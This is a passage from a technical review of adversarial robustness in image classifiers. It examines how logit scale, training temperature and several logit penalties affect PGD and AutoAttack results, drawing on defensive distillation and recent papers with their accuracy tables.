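Large logits make the equal-distance explanation less likely. If two wrong classes differ by only 0.1 after division by a temperature of 30, their raw logits differ by 3, and an attack at temperature 1 gives one 20 times the weight of the other. The measured distances become more uniform as the temperature rises, up to a point. But the researchers mapped each network's distances to a common range before comparing networks, which removes the scale that the attack's weights depend on.

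Attacking the network with its logits divided by the training temperature would distinguish between the two explanations. The division restores a usable gradient but weights the wrong classes even more evenly, so if PGD then succeeds, vanishing gradients were the problem. Croce and Hein had earlier used this method to get a much more accurate estimate for another network. PGD on the logit gap and the full AutoAttack would also show how much of the accuracy is real, but the paper reports neither.

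It does say that the networks are vulnerable to targeted attacks, though without figures. Both explanations predict this. An attack that pushes an image towards a chosen class t tries to lower −log p_t. When p_y is close to 1, the gradient of that loss is approximately

∇z_y − ∇z_t

which does not vanish however large the logits are. It also points towards a single class. Vulnerability to targeted attacks means that the networks are not robust, whichever explanation is right. Xuan and colleagues exclude two of AutoAttack's components, the difference of logits ratio and FAB, from their definition of untargeted attacks because each selects a rival class. Their claim therefore concerns one way of searching for adversarial examples, and an attacker is free to use another.

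### The precedent of defensive distillation

Defensive distillation had failed for much the same reason. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) trained the teacher and the student at a high temperature, then ran the student at temperature 1.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that the average ℓ1 norm of the logits was 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at temperature 100. In the distilled networks, the gradients of the softmax output were often so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to zero. Their attacks used the logits directly and succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. The 2025 recipe has no teacher, but it also raises the temperature for training and lowers it for testing, so the 2017 measurement makes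 the proportional growth of the logits more plausible.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina et al., 2024) reports a related effect in text classifiers. When a model's confidence was far out of line with its accuracy, attacks had trouble finding adversarial examples, so the model looked more robust. Adjusting the temperature at test time removed much of the apparent gain. Attacks on text replace words or characters instead of making small changes to pixels, so the result does not carry over directly to PGD on images, but adjusting the temperature is the remedy in both cases.

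### Temperature inside adversarial training

Xuan and colleagues also tried temperature in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with this loss:

cross-entropy of z(x)/τ + cross-entropy of z(x̃)

Here x is the unperturbed image and x̃ is the perturbed one. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 42.63% at temperature 1, 40.95% at 10 and 49.16% at 70. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 85.67% at temperature 1 to 84.28% at 70.

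Very large logits are a less likely cause here, because the loss on perturbed images uses temperature 1 and would penalise confident errors heavily. A simpler explanation is that a high temperature nearly switches off the first term. When τ is much larger than the logits, that term is approximately

log K − (z_y − average logit) / τ

for K classes. At temperature 70 its pull on the logits is about a seventieth of what the bracket alone would give, so the network trains almost entirely on perturbed images, as in ordinary adversarial training. What remains is a slight reward for larger gaps, the reverse of label smoothing. Dropping the first term altogether would be the right control. Xuan and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and do not report that comparison.

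### Four penalties and the scale of the logits

Temperature changes logit scale indirectly, while several recent penalties act on the outputs directly. A network can satisfy some of these penalties just by rescaling its logits, but not others.

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, penalise the variance of the ten logits around their mean z̄:

α · (1/K) · Σ_k (z_k − z̄)²

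This is logit squeezing with the common shift removed, since the sum is the squared norm of the centred logits. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, instead penalise the largest change in the logits that an attack can produce:

λ · max over x̃ of ‖z(x̃) − z(x)‖

The term resembles adversarial logit pairing, but the distance is not squared, and the attack maximizes the logit change instead of the loss.

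Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, divide each list of logits by its norm before comparing the two:

μ · (1 − p_y) · ‖ z(x)/‖z(x)‖ − z(x̃)/‖z(x̃)‖ ‖²

The factor 1 − p_y gives more weight to images on which the network is unsure. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, reward a wide spread between the probability of the true class and the others by subtracting this from the loss:

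β · √( Σ_k (p_k − p_y)² / (K − 1) )

They apply the reward only to perturbed images that the network still classifies correctly.

The table uses the cat photograph to show how each quantity depends on scale, leaving out the coefficients and the factor 1 − p_y. For the two penalties that compare an image with its perturbed version, we again assume that the attack lowers the cat logit by 1.1 and raises the dog logit by 1.1.

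| Quantity | Original logits | Logits multiplied by 3 | 10 added to each logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the logits (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.6 | 32.4 | 3.6 |
| Change under attack (Dai and colleagues) | 1.56 | 4.67 | 1.56 |
| Change after normalising (Liu and colleagues) | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.002 |
| Spread of probabilities (Fakorede and colleagues) | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The first two penalties push logits to be smaller, while the spread reward pushes them to be larger. The normalised distance doesn't depend on scale, but a network can reduce it by adding the same constant to all its logits. Subtracting the mean first would prevent this. The factor 1 − p_y also reintroduces a dependence on scale, because it falls from 0.20 to 0.003 when the cat's logits triple.

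### A variance penalty without adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues base their method on an analogy with the uncertainty relations of quantum mechanics. They argue that a classifier cannot have both an arbitrarily sharp decision boundary and uniformly low sensitivity. In their first intervention, they fine-tune a standardly trained network on masked images. To mask an image, they find the pixels where the product of normalised pixel value and normalised loss gradient is largest, and partly replace them with random values. They mask only images that the network misclassifies or classifies with very low confidence.

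The second version adds the variance penalty. It also adds a term that pulls the output for each masked image towards the output for a flat image of the same average brightness. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training | Unperturbed images | 20-step PGD | Self-adjusting PGD, cross-entropy | Self-adjusting PGD, difference of logits ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.52% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
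| Masking | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| Masking, variance penalty and flat-image term | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |

The masked network lost almost all its accuracy when the attack switched to a loss that does not depend on logit scale. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that masking affects only the cross-entropy gradient. It also means the network has almost no robustness, since an attacker can choose the loss.

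Adding the two output terms raised the lowest accuracy under any single attack from 1.28% to 36.92%. Accuracy under all the attacks combined could be well below 36.92%, because images classified correctly under one attack may be misclassified under another. Ordinary PGD and self-adjusting PGD use the same cross-entropy loss, yet their results differ by 26 points, compared with 0.2 for TRADES. Better step sizes therefore found many adversarial examples that ordinary PGD had missed, as in the logit-squeezed networks of 2018.

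The other architectures did worse. With all three interventions, the lowest scores were 14.59% for a small vision transformer and 21.89% for an EfficientNet, compared with 32.46% and 28.05% for TRADES. Zhang and colleagues did not run the full AutoAttack, and they present the method as a test of their theory rather than a complete defence. They stress that the finished network uses no masking or randomness at test time. This rules out two common causes of gradient masking, but logit squeezing used neither and still distorted the loss surface.

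The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of logit size, because the variance penalty and the flat-image term are introduced at the same time. A flat image contains nothing to recognise, so matching the output for it probably lowers confidence too, much as label smoothing does.

### Less change under attack

Dai and colleagues study a network that must withstand new kinds of attack after its first training. They derive an upper bound on the difference between a network's losses under two attacks. Apart from a sampling error, the bound is a constant times the sum of the largest logit changes that the two attacks can cause, so the losses stay close when both changes are small. The bound is less informative about accuracy, because a network could lower it by shrinking all its logits, which would also lower the pairing penalty.

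The penalty helped mainly against attacks that were absent from training. Dai and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. Under the full AutoAttack, the penalty changed accuracy at that limit from 69.70% to 69.84%. Accuracy rose from 28.41% to 34.00% against unseen ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, and from 2.08% to 48.23% against StAdv, which slightly moves parts of the image. However, StAdv ran for only 20 steps and may have missed adversarial examples.

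The penalty also reduced forgetting. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on StAdv alone, its accuracy under Euclidean perturbations fell by 24.25 points without the penalty and 7.62 with it. After they fine-tuned it on two further attacks, using a method that samples from all known attacks, the network correctly classified 34.92% of images under every attack, compared with 29.44% without the penalty.

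Dai and colleagues also trained a second set of networks against ℓ∞ perturbations from the start. On these networks, they compared the penalty with less compute-intensive versions that use random noise instead of an attack. They measured ℓ∞ accuracy with the targeted versions of self-adjusting PGD and FAB.

| Addition to ℓ∞ adversarial training | Unperturbed images | ℓ∞ attacks | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
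| None | 85.53% | 50.98% | 6.34% |
| Largest logit change | 83.18% | 51.47% | 19.50% |
| Logit change under Gaussian noise | 80.65% | 46.12% | 34.57% |
| Logit change under uniform noise | 78.04% | 40.59% | 42.25% |

The uniform noise ranged from −2 to 2. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as the budget of 8/255 implies, noise this strong overwhelms the image. The penalty then pulls the logits of every image towards those of random noise, so it resembles clean logit pairing more than a test of sensitivity near the image. If it shrank the logits as clean pairing does, smaller logits accompanied a drop of ten points under the ℓ∞ attacks. This evidence is only suggestive, because Dai and colleagues do not report logit norms for these networks and the noise changed more than the scale of the logits.

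### Relative logits and confident outputs

The normalised pairing term allows a closer comparison, because Liu and colleagues tested both it and pairing on absolute logits by adding each to adversarial training of a ResNet-18. The figures come from each network's best checkpoint under PGD.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unperturbed | CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
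|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 84.28% | 50.29% | 46.33% | 23.85% |
| With absolute pairing | 79.74% | 52.37% | 46.13% | 23.57% |
| With normalised pairing | 84.77% | 51.56% | 46.60% | 24.82% |

Absolute pairing gained two points under PGD and lost 0.2 under AutoAttack. Normalised pairing, whose loss cannot be reduced just by shrinking the logits, did slightly better than plain adversarial training under both attacks without losing accuracy on unperturbed images. Smaller logits were therefore not needed for pairing to help. But the gains under AutoAttack are only 0.3 and 1.0 points, and the normalised version also weights the images differently, so the two versions differ in more than logit scale.

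Most of the full method's advantage comes from weight averaging. After every epoch, Liu and colleagues average the network's current weights with those from earlier epochs, giving the earlier ones more weight as training goes on. With both parts of the method, the ResNet-18 scored 48.80% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 47.97% at the end. With plain adversarial training, accuracy fell from 46.33% to 41.36%. The method's lead was therefore 2.47 points at the best checkpoints and 6.61 points at the end, and much of the final lead comes from protection against robust overfitting.

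The pairing terms seemed to matter more on a WideResNet. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, weight averaging alone scored 48.35%, while adding absolute pairing raised this to 52.35% and normalised pairing to 53.83%. The large gain did not appear on CIFAR-100, where the corresponding scores were 29.47%, 28.94% and 30.07%.

Fakorede and colleagues push the outputs the other way, towards higher confidence. The toy model from the previous section shows how their reward should affect the logits. With two classes, the spread equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the true class. On a correctly classified image, cross-entropy pulls the logit gap wider with a strength of 1 − p, and the reward multiplies this by 1 + 2βp. At their setting of β = 3, the pull from correctly classified images becomes four to seven times as strong, while the pull from misclassified images is unchanged. If the network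 classifies 60% of perturbed images correctly, the gap that minimises the loss rises from 0.4 to 2.3, although no prediction changes.

Robust accuracy rose under the full AutoAttack, averaged over three training runs:

| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | With the spread reward |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.95% | 49.56% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 51.92% | 53.57% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.07% | 26.38% |
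| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.95% | 47.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 17.91% | 20.01% |

The gain on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet was 1.2 points at β = 1 and peaked at 1.7 points at β = 3. The standard deviations between runs were about 0.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Larger logits should not have hidden adversarial examples either, since AutoAttack includes a loss that does not depend on logit scale.

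Fakorede and colleagues did not measure the logits, so the wider gaps are a prediction. The reward also changes which images dominate training, as well as how large the outputs become. But Kanai and colleagues had measured wider gaps with their one-vs-the-rest loss, which also raised accuracy under AutoAttack by one to two points. Within adversarial training, a loss that increases the logits can therefore improve robustness at least as reliably as the penalties that reduce them.
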